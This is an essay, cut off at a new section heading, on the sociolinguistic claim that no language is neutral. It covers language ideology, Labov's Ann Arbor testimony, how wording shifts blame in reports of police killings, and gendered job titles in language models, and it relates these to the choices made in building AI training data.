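# Is Any Language Neutral? The Sociolinguistic Critique and AI Training Data

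## What sociolinguists mean when they say language is never neutral

Sociolinguistics is the study of how language varies between groups of people and of the social effects of that variation. A language variety is any distinguishable form of a language, such as a regional dialect, the formal register of a courtroom or a national standard. The standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and governments have codified and treat as correct. Sociolinguists generally reject the common view that the standard is the plain form of the language, free of accent and attitude, from which other varieties depart. They often express this objection by saying that language is never neutral.

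The slogan that language is never neutral matters more in practice now that companies build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from text that people have written. Companies that look for a neutral form of English to train on can find one only if it exists. If it doesn't, they are choosing between groups of speakers when they decide which text to use, whether or not they see the choice that way.

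### Four claims under one slogan

The slogan is hard to assess because people use it to make at least four claims, which require different evidence. It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

The most familiar meaning is that wording evaluates what it describes. A parent calls a child persistent and a neighbour calls the same child stubborn. Both are describing the same behaviour, and each judges it through the choice of adjective alone. Names can do this too. Outsiders call an endangered language of the Istrian peninsula in Croatia "Istro-Romanian". Its speakers do not use the name because it implies a Romanian identity that they have never embraced, the linguist Zvjezdana Vrzić explains in STIAS's *Epistemic integrity and political values in language scholarship* (2026), an account of a research group at a South African institute for advanced study. Croatia reserves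 direct funding for groups that identify as national minorities, so the speakers have also gone without that money by declining the identity.

Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of evaluation is part of what words mean or of how people use them. Either way, the claim that language is never neutral is more convincing for some sentences than for others. It is hard to find a value judgment in "the train leaves at 9.14", and a critic who sees one there has to point to the speaker's decision to mention the train, not to the wording.

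Another claim is that the form of people's speech signals who they are, and that listeners judge them for it. In *Revisiting Theory and Method in Language Ideology Research*, Judith Irvine, a linguistic anthropologist born in Baltimore, describes typing a question about Maryland accents into Google and reading the discussion threads that came up. Contributors sorted speech by county, argued over how Southern it sounded, and parodied it in comic spellings. One reported that people from out of state remarked on a pronunciation of "Google" as "Gewgle". The pronunciation doesn't change which company is meant, but listeners learned something about the speaker from it. In another thread, a contributor called the local speech "one of the most annoying things I hear". Researchers measure such reactions by presenting the same content in two language varieties and asking people to rate the speakers.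 The claim can safely be applied to all language, since every utterance has to take some form, but it doesn't address whether the content is true.

The same discussion illustrates a third claim, that a standard variety belongs to a particular group but is presented as belonging to no one. A lifelong resident of Annapolis described the state's accents by region, including a Baltimore accent and a tidewater Southern one, and called the speech of Montgomery County and most of Howard County "generic American/no accent". People there do have an accent, but the writer had stopped noticing it as one. The claim is partly historical, and one can test it by asking whose speech a given standard came from and who has to change how they speak to use it.

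The last claim is that people's beliefs about language vary with their social position. An office manager who thinks that good English is simply clear English probably writes the kind that the office already rewards. Irvine (2018), in *Divided Values, Shadow Languages*, describes a clearer example from her fieldwork among Wolof people in Senegal, where griots are a low-ranking hereditary caste of praise-singers and orators, and nobles are the higher-ranking caste who hire them. Nobles admired plain speech and few words, and one said that the griots' loud, high, elaborate delivery "deforms the voice". Nobles also held that griots would say anything for money. Griots, describing the same performances, told her that they valued the craft for its own sake, including its technique and historical accuracy, and that the gifts were incidental. Kroskrity argues more generally in *Language ideologies*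 that people build their beliefs about language out of their own social experience, and that these beliefs often reflect their political and economic interests.

### How a way of speaking becomes a kind of person

The technical name for such beliefs is language ideology. In 1979, the anthropologist Michael Silverstein gave the field its founding definition, describing language ideologies as sets of beliefs that language users put forward "as a rationalization or justification of perceived language structure and use". Until then, according to *Language Ideologies* (2015), North American linguistic anthropologists had largely neglected what speakers think about language. The word "perceived" matters because people justify the language they believe they hear, which may differ from what a recording would show.

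Silverstein meant beliefs that people state aloud. Two years earlier, Shirley Heath had used a similar term for ideas so self-evident to a group that nobody needs to state them. Later researchers study both, so a language ideology is now any set of beliefs about language, often unspoken, by which people justify how they use it and whose use counts. Some researchers locate ideologies in institutional practices, such as school curricula and teacher-training materials, rather than in individual minds. Lewis (2018) takes this view in *A critique of the principle of error correction*, following the anthropologist Kathryn Woolard. On this view, a spelling test can embody an ideology even if the people who set it have no strong opinions about spelling.

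Social indexing is the way a linguistic form points to a kind of speaker or situation, beyond its literal meaning. "Gewgle" refers to a search engine and also indexes the speaker as a Marylander. Indexing is only an association, but in 2000 Irvine and Susan Gal described three processes by which people turn such associations into beliefs about what other people are like.

They called the first iconization. *Iconization, Fractal Recursivity, and Erasure* (Andronis, 2004) quotes their definition, in which people attribute "cause and immediate necessity" to a link between a group and its speech that may only be an accident of history or convention. Wolof griots speak fast and excitedly in performance and nobles speak slowly, so people conclude that griots are excitable by nature and nobles are restrained. They hear each group's way of speaking as resembling its temperament. Gal and Irvine later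 renamed the process rhematization to stress that the resemblance lies in how people interpret the sign, as *Signs of Difference de Susan Gal & Judith Irvine* (Nair, 2024) notes.

Fractal recursivity means that people reuse a contrast between groups inside one of the groups, or apply it on a larger scale. At griots' own family events, senior griots sit still and say little, as nobles do. When only nobles are present, junior nobles talk faster and at a higher pitch and relay other people's messages, as griots do. Mary Andronis found the same pattern in Ecuador, where Spanish speakers look down on speakers of the indigenous language Quichua, and Quichua speakers from the Amazon and the highlands also distinguish themselves from each other.

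Erasure happens when people ignore whatever does not fit their ideology about a language. In Irvine and Gal's example, Serbian speakers noticed that Macedonian nouns take few endings, concluded that the language "had no grammar" and that its speakers were simple country people, and overlooked the complexity of its verbs. Andronis's collection of statements about Quichua includes the claim that it is a dialect without grammar. Here the ideology contains a factual error, which anyone can show by writing out the verb system.

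### Woolard on authenticity and anonymity

These processes explain how listeners come to hear some speech as marked, but not how they come to hear other speech as neutral. Woolard has worked on that second question for decades, mostly in Catalonia. In *Language and Identity Choice in Catalonia*, Woolard (2005) asks what gives people authority, the ability to command and convince an audience by virtue of the language they use. She argues that in modern Western societies this authority usually rests on one of two ideologies, which she calls authenticity and anonymity.

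Under an ideology of authenticity, a language has value because it belongs to a particular community and place. Listeners often care more about what a voice reveals about the speaker than about what the speaker says. For example, a Corsican told the sociolinguist Ghjacumu Thiers that they disliked a proposed standard for the island's language because it was "a nowhere Corsican", traceable to no region. Authenticity helps minority languages survive, but it also limits their use. As Woolard told Gershon (2017), in *Kit Woolard on her new book, Singular and Plural*, people take an authentic language to be fit only for expressing its own community's perspective. Outsiders who use it seem to be trespassing, while members of the community seem to be betraying themselves if they use another language.

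A language can gain authority from anonymity, because it seems to belong to nobody in particular. Woolard traces this idea to a picture of public debate in which citizens set aside their private interests and speak as anyone might. What they say then appears to come from no standpoint, which Woolard describes with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "a view from nowhere". These citizens are also supposed to speak in a "voice from nowhere", in which listeners hear no region, class or ethnic group. People then treat the standard variety as if it showed the speaker's reasoning directly. Sociolinguists use the term "standard language ideology" for the belief that one variety is inherently more correct, clear or neutral than the others, and anonymity is the part of that ideology that concerns neutrality.

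People have to work to produce this impression. In nineteenth-century Hungary, many of the linguists and activists who created the modern standard were not native speakers of Hungarian. According to Gal's history, which Woolard summarises, these creators said that the standard came from the inherent laws of the language, not from any group or class. In the United States, the sociologist Joshua Fishman argued in the 1960s that immigrants took up English readily because Americans did not regard it as belonging to any ethnic group.

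The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called this response by listeners "misrecognition". They recognise the authority of the dominant language, but not the history and differences in power that gave it that authority. In his account, schools contribute much to this by teaching the speech of particular groups as though it were naturally authoritative. Woolard compares the process to money laundering, in which a legitimate institution hides where the capital came from. It is a case of erasure, and the people whom the standard leaves out are the least likely to be deceived. Woolard says that young Black Americans overwhelmingly reject school English as "Too White", although she gives no figures.

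Spanish illustrates a failed attempt to make a language anonymous. In 1985 the linguist Ángel López García proposed that Spanish began as a shared contact language between Basque and Romance speakers, with its origin "everywhere and nowhere", and that Castile took it over only later. Woolard examines how people used this history as a founding story for a Spain united by a language without owners, without judging whether it is accurate. Later writers used similar themes to argue against the country's other languages. Gregorio Salvador called Spanish pure linguistic essence, and Juan Ramón Lodares linked the survival of minority languages to illiteracy and backwardness, even though Catalonia had led Spain's modernisation. Many Catalans, however, heard Spanish as coming from a specific place, above all under Franco's dictatorship. In Woolard's analysis, even the case for Spanish as a practical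 world language depends on authenticity, because much of its commercial value in the United States comes from Latinos who keep it as a sign of who they are.

Catalan had the opposite difficulty. Its supporters wanted it to become an ordinary public language after Catalonia regained self-government in 1979, but people still heard it as a mark of "Catalan Catalans". In the late 1980s Woolard visited a class in a working-class, Spanish-speaking school in Barcelona. The teacher told the pupils that a person's choice of language showed whether they felt Catalan or Spanish. The pupils disagreed and said that social marginalisation kept them from speaking Catalan. They expected to use it at university, where they thought it was the normal language. In Woolard's fieldwork of that period, however, the young people from Spanish-speaking homes who adopted the new public Catalan were middle class or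 above, while working-class pupils still heard it as other people's language.

That changed over the following decades. When Woolard traced her former informants twenty years later, several who as teenagers had been determined to speak only Spanish had become comfortable, proud bilinguals. By 2017 she was describing rival claims that each language was anonymous and cosmopolitan. So a language can gain or lose anonymity within a lifetime, which would be odd if anonymity were a property of its grammar.

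People who repeat the slogan tend to overlook the limits of Woolard's evidence. She stresses that she is describing ideologies rather than objective realities. She shows that people believe certain languages are neutral and how that belief benefits some of them, but not that every sentence in standard Spanish favours Castile. People outside the group where a standard originated can also make it their own, as her bilinguals did with Catalan, and a variety can be very useful because it is widely shared, even if it isn't neutral.

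Language planners have tried to build standards that belong to no one group, with Basque and Indonesian among others, and Andronis describes one such attempt in Ecuador. Unified Quichua, the form that the bilingual schools adopted, had no native speakers when its designers introduced it, though its word forms were closer to some highland dialects. It was about as close as planners can get to a standard that belongs to no one, but within a generation speakers in the Amazonian province of Napo heard it as highland speech and rejected it. They pointed to words such as *mashi*, "friend", though most of the evidence suggests that highlanders hadn't used them before the reform either.

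### If no language is neutral, neither is the critique

A sceptic can apply the claim that language is never neutral to the sociolinguists who make it. If everyone's beliefs about language come from a social position, so does the belief that standard English is really one group's English. Sociolinguists have their own positions and interests, including careers built on studying stigmatised varieties. If they exempt themselves, they concede that some people can view language without a social position; otherwise, it is unclear why anyone should prefer their account to that of Lodares or the Serbian speakers who thought Macedonian had no grammar.

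Irvine takes the second option and argues that it does no damage. Calling other people's ideas an ideology, in the sense of false consciousness, would mean claiming special access to the truth, and "no mere human can have a God's-eye view". She proposes that ideology is partial in two senses, neither of which makes it false. It is incomplete, because there are always other ways of seeing the same thing, and it is interested, because it comes from someone with values and purposes. She adds the critic Terry Eagleton's point that nobody could survive on a view of the world that was wrong throughout, so any lasting ideology must connect with reality somewhere. In the Maryland case, she does not call either side's account false. The amateurs on the discussion threads noticed traces of Southern speech and knew what those implied locally, while the Wikipedia entry, which students in a sociolinguistics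 class had first drafted, concentrated on class and race in Baltimore.

This answers the charge of self-refutation. A map of an underground railway is incomplete and drawn for passengers, yet it shows the stations in the right order. A sociologist's account of standard English can be partial in the same way and still be correct.

It does less to settle disputes between partial accounts. Irvine (2007), in *Six Impossible Things before Breakfast*, imagines one person who is certain that a cat is a robot from Mars and another who thinks it is an imp serving Satan. The cat's behaviour may fit both theories, and the two could talk for some time before discovering that they disagree. Irvine is interested in what happens when such mismatches surface. Someone who has to decide whether a child is hard of hearing, or whether a document is badly written, also needs a way to find out who is right.

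### Labov and the Ann Arbor trial

William Labov, one of the founders of American sociolinguistics, faced that problem in a courtroom. In 1977 lawyers for fifteen Black children from a low-income housing project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sued the children's school, the school district and the state board of education. The school had classified some of the children as learning disabled, among other labels. Labov's *Objectivity and commitment in linguistic science* (1982) describes a hearing test that staff gave to one child, R., who had "extreme difficulty" telling certain sounds apart. The test included pairs such as "pin" and "pen" or "sheaf" and "sheath". Many speakers of African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many Black Americans use, pronounce the words in these pairs alike. The testers had mistaken a dialect difference for a hearing problem. The case illustrates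 the claim about standard varieties, since the test measured hearing only for children who spoke as its designers assumed.

Labov testified for the children, knowing the argument against doing so. Half a century earlier, the judge Learned Hand had written that a scholar who joins a fight for justice cannot also "keep an open ear to the cold voice of doubt". Labov responded with principles for both objectivity and commitment. He argued that data provide weaker confirmation of a theory the more control the investigator has over them, the longer the delay between observing and recording, and the more their likely errors resemble those of the work they are meant to confirm. He also argued that scientists who learn that their data invalidate a widespread and consequential idea must bring the error to the widest possible audience, and that linguists who have gathered data from a community owe that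 community the use of what they have learned when it needs their help.

The objectivity rules are meant to limit the effects of investigators' partiality. Linguists had quarrelled bitterly over whether AAE descended from a creole, a language that grows out of contact between speakers of several others, or from the dialects of white Southerners. Part of the evidence concerned the verb "to be", which AAE speakers can leave out, as in "he tired". John Baugh compared several sets of recordings and texts. Before a noun, "is" was omitted in 14% of cases in a Harlem group, 32% among adults in Los Angeles and 11% in texts of Gullah, a creole of the American Southeast. Before a future form such as "gonna", the figures were 78%, 72% and 88%. Different researchers had collected these data in different ways, so a shared mistake was unlikely to explain the common pattern.

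Labov is also frank about what he had missed because of his own position. His team in the 1960s favoured features they could count, and they resisted the creole theory partly because they disliked its supporters' descriptions. Black students who came to his university in the early 1970s showed him that he had badly underestimated how far AAE verbs differ in meaning from those of other dialects. John Rickford demonstrated one such difference by asking participants whether the sentence "She been married", with stress on "been", gave them the idea that she is married now. Of the 25 Black participants, 23 said yes, compared with 8 of the 25 white participants.

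This result bears on the sceptic's dilemma. The researchers' backgrounds influenced what they thought to test but did not determine the answer, because anyone can repeat Rickford's experiment, including someone with no sympathy for its purpose. One can therefore believe that all knowledge of language starts from a position and still accept that some of it is sound.

The children won in July 1979. The judge ordered the school board to produce a plan to help teachers identify children who spoke the variety and use that knowledge in teaching them to read standard English. Labov had at first expected to conclude that linguists should be objective first and committed afterwards. After reviewing the record, he decided that the two could not be separated so neatly. He saw that people had joined the research and stayed in it because of their commitment, and that defending Black children together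 had made rival linguists willing to listen to one another.

That last admission lends some support to Hand's worry, because allies may reach a consensus partly because they are allies. The trial did not fully test the consensus either. The defence lawyers cross-examined hard but called no witnesses of their own, which Labov takes as a sign that no linguist was willing to contradict the plaintiffs' experts. The counts and the experiment are better grounds for confidence than the linguists' agreement.

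Mark Lewis raises a different objection, doubting Labov's assumption that correcting mistaken beliefs changes institutions. He argues that material interests also sustain racism, so facts alone will not remove it. The aftermath in Ann Arbor supports him. Geneva Smitherman, the linguist who had assembled the expert witnesses, later recalled that the district's plan was underfunded, ran for a single year, gave staff twenty hours of training and specified no special language teaching for the children who had sued. Lewis's objection is a serious challenge to Labov's theory of social change, but it does not affect Labov's linguistic findings.

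Some sociolinguists now reject talk of neutrality altogether. When someone asked the group that STIAS hosted in 2026 where scholarship ends and activism begins, the Norwegian linguist Unn Røyneland answered that "objective neutrality in our field is an illusion". Vrzić said that she could not keep up the façade of being only an objective researcher. These short replies combine neutrality and objectivity, which Labov's case shows can be separate. Røyneland and Labov could both be right if being neutral means taking no side and being objective means, as it did for Labov, working so that the evidence can go against you. Labov took a side, but he also tried to work that way.

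A difference remains with Bjørn Ramberg, the group's philosopher, who wants a notion of scholarly integrity for disciplines in which the pursuit of justice constrains the pursuit of knowledge. Labov's principles already allow justice to constrain which questions researchers ask and how they treat the people who answer them, but not which findings they accept. If Ramberg's constraint extends to findings, the sceptic's complaint applies again in full.

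### Where the choices fall in building a language model

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Building a model involves four stages, and people choose whose language to use at each stage.

Developers first collect text, much of it from copies of the public web, along with books, computer code and licensed material. They decide which sources and languages to include. Much of the text comes from people who write a lot online, and little of it is in language varieties that people mostly speak.

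Next they filter the text, removing duplicates, spam and pages in languages they do not want. Many also use a quality filter, a program that scores or tests documents to select which ones to keep. Somebody has to give that program a rule or a set of examples of good writing, and particular people wrote those examples. The remaining documents make up the training corpus.

Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, looks the most mechanical. The program processes a stretch of the corpus, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually follows more likely next time. If *p* is the probability it gave to that word, its penalty is −log *p*, and training lowers the average penalty across trillions of words. The formula does not favor any variety of language, but the average penalty is lowest when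 the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. The model will therefore assign a high probability to a construction such as "he tired" only in the kinds of context where the corpus contains it. Developers also set the mixture, that is, how heavily to weight each source and how many times to repeat it.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers first train it on examples of good answers, then pay annotators to compare different answers to the same request. Developers commonly train a second program to predict the annotators' preferences and adjust the model towards answers that score well. Other models now do much of the rating, following written instructions from the developers. Developers choose whom to hire, what the instructions say about clear or professional language, and what to do when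 raters disagree. If they keep only the majority's preference, the model learns to write in the way that sounds right to that majority.

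## How wording carries a judgement: police killings and job titles

In June 1975, police in white-ruled Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) fired on a crowd in a Black township of the capital, Salisbury. Early reports put the death toll at eleven. The next morning's headline in the Guardian was "Police shoot 11 dead in Salisbury riot". The Times ran "Rioting blacks shot dead by police as ANC leaders meet", referring to the African National Council, which opposed white rule. Tony Trew, a researcher at the University of East Anglia, compared the coverage in a chapter of *Language and Control* (1979), a book in which Hodge, Fowler and colleagues argued for a "critical linguistics" that would expose distortion in ordinary language.

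Trew argued that a writer can pass judgement through grammar as well as through a word like "stubborn". The Guardian made the police the subject of an active verb. The Times put the dead first and mentioned the police afterwards, and its editorial a day later referred to "the rioting and sad loss of life in Salisbury", a phrase that leaves out the police. Trew read this sequence as ideological, because each rewording made an awkward fact about the police easier to fit into a story about disorder.

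The two headlines differ in vocabulary as well as grammar, since "rioting blacks" already suggests a reason for the shooting. Keeping the vocabulary as similar as possible makes the effect of the grammar easier to see.

| Wording | Who fired | What the writer asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Police shot eleven demonstrators dead. | Police, in first position | Police killed eleven people |
| Eleven demonstrators were shot dead by police. | Police, in last position | The same |
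| Eleven demonstrators were shot dead. | Not stated | Somebody killed eleven people |
| The loss of eleven lives in Salisbury … | Not stated | Nothing yet |

The first two sentences are true in the same circumstances, so the passive alone changes whom the sentence is about without hiding anything. The third sentence omits the police, which linguists call agent deletion. Readers can still infer that someone fired the shot.

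The fourth is a nominalization, a noun phrase that stands in for a verb. The writer has to add a verb to turn it into a claim, as in "The loss of eleven lives in Salisbury has raised tension". Readers who want to argue with that sentence will argue about whether tension has risen, because the writer has taken the deaths for granted. But a nominalization can also identify both the killers and the victims, as in "the police killing of eleven demonstrators".

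The active version also selects from the facts. It leaves out whether the crowd threw stones and whether the police gave a warning. Trew rejected the idea that the active version states the plain facts and the others depart from it, writing that there are no "'raw', uninterpreted, theory-free facts". But he and his colleagues also described the other versions as "transformations", which suggests an untransformed original.

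### Police killings on American television

Trew studied too few newspaper reports to show how common these patterns are, and he did not test whether they changed anyone's mind. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) addresses both questions for police killings in the United States. It counts four kinds of "obfuscation", its word for grammar that obscures who did what: the passive ("a man was killed by a police officer"), the passive with no agent ("a man was killed"), nominalization ("officer-involved shooting") and intransitive verbs ("a man died"), which need no agent.

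The researchers matched closed captions of American television news from 2013 to 2019 to databases of killings by police and by civilians. One program grouped all the words in a story that referred to the same person. Another identified who did the killing or shooting, and to whom, for each such verb. The final sample held about 193,000 stories on 5,759 killings by police and 7,943 by civilians.

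Reporters often write "a man was shot" because nobody knows who fired, so the researchers kept only civilian killings in which the story named a suspect. Even so, 36% of sentences about police killings contained some obfuscation, compared with 29% for civilian killings. After adjusting for the victim's age, sex and race, the station and the local market, the gap was 7.4 percentage points. In the opening sentences of stories, it was 12 points. The gap hardly changed when the researchers removed domestic violence cases or gave every victim equal weight, and they found a broadly similar pattern in 166 newspapers.

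These totals include ordinary passives that still mention the police. Sentences with no explicit agent account for only 3.4 of the 7.4 points, and for 7.1 of the 12 points in opening sentences. This part of the gap matters most because of what the researchers found when they tested readers.

In March 2022, researchers gave 2,402 American adults a short news story about a real police killing, with identifying details removed. Depending on the version, they read that "a police officer killed a 52-year-old man", or that the man "was killed by a police officer", "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" or "died in an officer-involved shooting". Half of the stories also said that he "was reportedly armed". The researchers had registered their predictions in advance.

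Readers of the two "officer-involved" versions were 9 percentage points, or 13%, less likely to hold the officer morally responsible than readers of the active version. Their support for penalties from the officer's department was 7% lower, and for legal penalties 8% lower. When dividing a hypothetical $100 between a charity for police reform and one for officers' well-being, they gave about $2.50 less to reform. The ordinary passive made no significant difference to blame or to support for punishment. On this evidence, the problem is the missing agent rather than the passive, which style guides and press critics have complained about for years.

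The clause about the weapon also lowered perceived responsibility by 9 points, so the grammar affected that judgement about as much as saying the dead man had a weapon. The grammar affected support for punishment much less than the weapon clause did, which cut support for departmental penalties by 19% and for legal penalties by 22%.

To check whether readers of the vaguer versions realised that the police had killed the man, the researchers asked participants to retell the story and coded half of the answers. In the active group, 92% made it explicit that an officer had shot or killed someone. The figure was only 2 points lower for "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", but 16 points lower for "died". So "died" left some readers with less information, but most readers of "was killed" seem to have understood who fired and still judged the officer more gently.

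Participants also tended to copy the grammar they had read, using the active voice less often in their retellings. Language models learn from a great deal of news text, so they could pick up the same pattern.

The experiment does not separate the effect of leaving out the agent from the effect of the phrase "officer-involved shooting", which the researchers added to both agentless versions. This flaw was hard to avoid, because without some mention of the police, readers of "a man was killed" could not have answered questions about an officer.

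Moreno-Medina and colleagues also looked for effects outside the laboratory, using a national survey of attitudes to police funding, but this is much weaker evidence than their experiment. They report that a ten-point rise in obfuscation in local coverage was associated with 9.5% more support for funding. That figure is hard to accept because the coefficient in their table, 0.034 on a five-point scale, implies an increase of about 0.1% if the share of obfuscated sentences runs from 0 to 1, as it does elsewhere in the article.

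Trew attributed this kind of wording to the newspaper's outlook. In the American data, however, obfuscation was no more common on stations owned by Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster, or in Republican-leaning markets. For 60 killings, the researchers could compare the coverage with the police department's own published account. Coverage tended to be vaguer when the police account was vaguer, most strongly on local stations. This could partly reflect the incidents themselves, since a confused event might independently produce a vague police report and a vague broadcast. But copying from the police is a plausible explanation, and it requires no political motive in the newsroom. The gap in obfuscation between police and civilian killings was also wider when the victim had no reported weapon, at 13 points against 5.8. Those are the cases in which a department has most reason to choose its words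 carefully.

### Congressman, congresswoman, congressperson

Job titles are a different case, because none of the options praises or blames the person who holds the job. Feminist campaigners promoted titles such as "congressperson" so that women would not have to work under a male label, and more recent advocates have added that these titles include nonbinary people. A writer who uses "congressman" for members in general treats the male form as the default. Using "congresswoman" implies that a job title should mention gender, while using "congressperson" implies that it should not. Even writers with no opinion on the matter have to choose a title, and readers who know about the dispute may guess at their politics from that choice.

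An obvious way out is to ask for whichever word is correct. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, tested what happens when people ask language models for that. They used 52 sets of job titles and similar nouns in sentences such as "Casey is a ___", with 40 different first names. For each sentence they took the probability that the model gave to each of the three forms and calculated the gender-neutral form's share:

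*p*(reform) = *p*(neutral) / [*p*(neutral) + *p*(feminine) + *p*(masculine)]

If a model gives "congressperson" a probability of 0.02, "congresswoman" 0.01 and "congressman" 0.05, the share is 0.02/0.08, or 25%.

The researchers then added different instructions before the sentence. Some asked for language that was "correct", "natural" or had some other good quality. Others asked the model to sound progressive, liberal or conservative. A third set replaced the political labels with attitudes, such as wanting to be inclusive or to follow traditional values. If the share under "correct" was significantly closer to the share under "conservative" than to the share under the progressive labels, they counted that as a conservative bias in what the model treated as correct.

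The researchers tested nine models: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of Meta's Llama. OpenAI withdrew access to the necessary probabilities partway through, so its models were tested on only 12 of the 52 sets. For job titles, the comparison with political labels was mixed, with some models leaning each way. In the comparison with attitudes, "correct" and "natural" language came out closer to the conservative attitudes in almost every case. The researchers ran the same tests on "they" as a pronoun for one named person. The models rarely chose "they", and the good qualities were again closer to the conservative label.

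Watson and colleagues call this a conservative bias, but the job titles do not support so strong a conclusion. Much of the difference between the two comparisons arose because "inclusive" prompts produced more gender-neutral titles than "progressive" ones did. This is unsurprising, since asking for inclusive language is close to asking for gender-neutral titles outright. The method also records only which side is nearer. If a model chose the neutral title 30% of the time under "traditional values", 45% under "correct" and 70% under "inclusive", the result would count as conservative, though it could as easily be called a compromise.

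Some of the title sets are also odd, with "cow herder" as the neutral form of "cowboy" and "maniac" as the neutral form of "madman". A model may prefer "cowboy" simply because it is the usual word. Every prompt used the same sets, so the odd ones don't create the bias by themselves, but they make the averages harder to interpret.

A second experiment gave firmer evidence, showing that the models' choices changed with how much the prompt drew attention to wording. Most models became more likely to choose the neutral title when the prompt simply listed the three alternatives first, without mentioning inclusion. A chatbot might therefore recommend "congressperson" when a user asks about the title and write "congressman" in the next document. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well favour different titles. Even so, a model asked for "correct" language has to choose between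 wordings based on patterns in its training, and the user may not notice that it made a choice.

### Is the judgement in the word or in its use?

Philosophers use "thick terms" for words such as "cruel", "brave" and "lewd", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. Many have assumed that the evaluation is part of the meaning, so that "lewd" means something like "sexually explicit in a bad way". Pekka Väyrynen argues that it is not in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013).

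Väyrynen concludes that the negative judgement "lewd" carries isn't part of the word's meaning. Speakers convey it by using the word among people with certain shared attitudes, much as "some of the students passed" usually conveys that some failed. If badness were part of the meaning, a woman who sees nothing wrong with sexual display should be happy to say that an explicit cabaret wasn't lewd, since she doesn't think it was bad. She will probably avoid the word, because "the show wasn't lewd" still seems to accept that shows can be at fault for being explicit. Ordinary parts of a word's meaning don't survive denial like this. Denying that Tom is a bachelor, for example, doesn't imply that he is unmarried.

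This argument doesn't settle the question, because some conventional parts of meaning survive denial. "He stopped smoking" and "he didn't stop smoking" both suggest that he used to smoke, and many linguists attribute that to the verb "stop". The evaluation in "lewd" could work in a similar way. It also seems easier to remove the evaluation from some words than from others. A theatre review might call a play "lewd, and none the worse for it", but "cruel, and none the worse for it" sounds like an admission that the writer approves of cruelty.

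If Väyrynen is right, the judgement comes from people's choice of words rather than from the words themselves. Anyone who thought the judgement was part of a word's meaning would have to give that up, but this hardly weakens the practical argument. The dictionary meaning of "officer-involved shooting" doesn't excuse the officer, yet readers who saw the phrase were still more lenient. Job titles fit his account even better. "Firefighter" is as gender-neutral as "congressperson", but it hardly suggests a political position any more because nearly everyone uses it.

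If the judgement a word carries depends on who is speaking and to whom, an automatic bias detector that uses a list of loaded words will miss some judgements and flag some sentences that contain none. This is one reason Wikipedia's guidance on loaded words leaves so much to its editors' discretion.

### Do the analysts find only what they expect?

Trew's work helped to start the field now called critical discourse analysis, which studies how texts express and maintain power. Linguists have attacked its methods almost from the start. Henry Widdowson complained of work in which "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's Children*, quotes that remark and develops the criticism from a position friendlier to the field. He thinks many of the field's observations are correct, but that its practitioners haven't shown that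 they are.

Stubbs's main objection is that the argument is circular. An analyst infers a newspaper's beliefs from its grammar, then offers the grammar as evidence that language shapes belief, with no separate evidence of what anyone believes. His example is the agentless passive. A writer may leave out the agent to protect someone, but also because readers already know who it was, because it doesn't matter, or to save space. An analyst who picks the first explanation is assuming it. Stubbs asks for comparisons with other texts, representative samples, and evidence of belief that doesn't come from language.

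He illustrates the value of comparison with an example of his own. In a corpus of 200 million words, "little girl" was nearly twenty times as common as "small girl", while "little boy" was only twice as common as "small boy". Few speakers would guess the size of that difference, and a critic could not have demonstrated it by quoting one "little girl" from one story.

In *The Case against Critical Discourse Analysis Reopened*, de Beaugrande (2006) likened Widdowson's 2004 book on the subject to a bowling match in which one player sets the pins in the gutter, where he can't miss. Widdowson may have picked weak examples, but that would defend only the better work in the field, and Stubbs's request for independent evidence applies to that work too.

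The American study meets much of that request. It has a comparison group and a very large sample, and it asks readers what they think. It also addresses one of Stubbs's innocent explanations. The study counted each sentence separately, so "the man was shot" counted as obfuscation even if the previous sentence had made it clear that police fired. That can't explain the gap in opening sentences, which have no sentence before them, and the gap is larger there.

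The study also has this fault, however, because it classed the ordinary passive as obfuscation before testing it, and then found that the passive obscured very little. A related objection is that readers may form the same mental picture from different sentences. Hart's *Event-Construal in Press Reports of Violence in Political Protests* addresses this by comparing reports of two protests in the Telegraph and the Guardian, and finds systematic differences in how the papers presented the violence. But differences between texts can't show what readers picture, and the experiment favours the sceptics on the ordinary passive.

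So the criticism rules out inferring a writer's politics from a verb. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that some wordings shift readers' judgements, provided that somebody has measured the shift. Stubbs was more pessimistic and thought that even well-documented interpretations remain "ultimately circular". That may be true of interpretations, but measuring a difference between randomly assigned groups of readers isn't circular, because the difference could have been zero, and for the passive it nearly was.

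### Some wordings are less loaded than others

A reader outside linguistics may object that "police shot a man" is less loaded than "police executed a man" or "police neutralised a threat". Journalists have a reason to prefer the first, which they wouldn't have if every wording were equally partisan.

It isn't right, and nothing in the evidence implies it. The first sentence commits the writer to less than the other two, which already imply an answer to whether the officer should have fired. A police spokesperson and the dead man's family could both accept the first as accurate, even if they disagreed on that question. Agreement between opponents is a reasonable test of how loaded a description is, and it doesn't require anyone to be free of a perspective.

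The test is limited because the family and the spokesperson might agree on every word of a sentence and still disagree about what it leaves out. The active headline in the experiment was accurate with or without "reportedly armed", and that phrase affected judgements at least as much as the grammar did. Whatever verb the journalist chose, they would still have had to decide whether to include it. Writers can reduce the judgement in their wording a good deal more than in their selection of facts.

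The test also seems to fail when people are arguing about the wording itself, as with "congressman" and "congressperson". Even then, a writer can often find a term both sides will accept. "Member of Congress" is accurate, old-fashioned and unlikely to annoy anyone. It still favours the reformers, who get most of what they wanted because it leaves out gender, but their opponents don't have to say "congressperson".

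## Wikipedia's neutral point of view: neutrality as an editing rule

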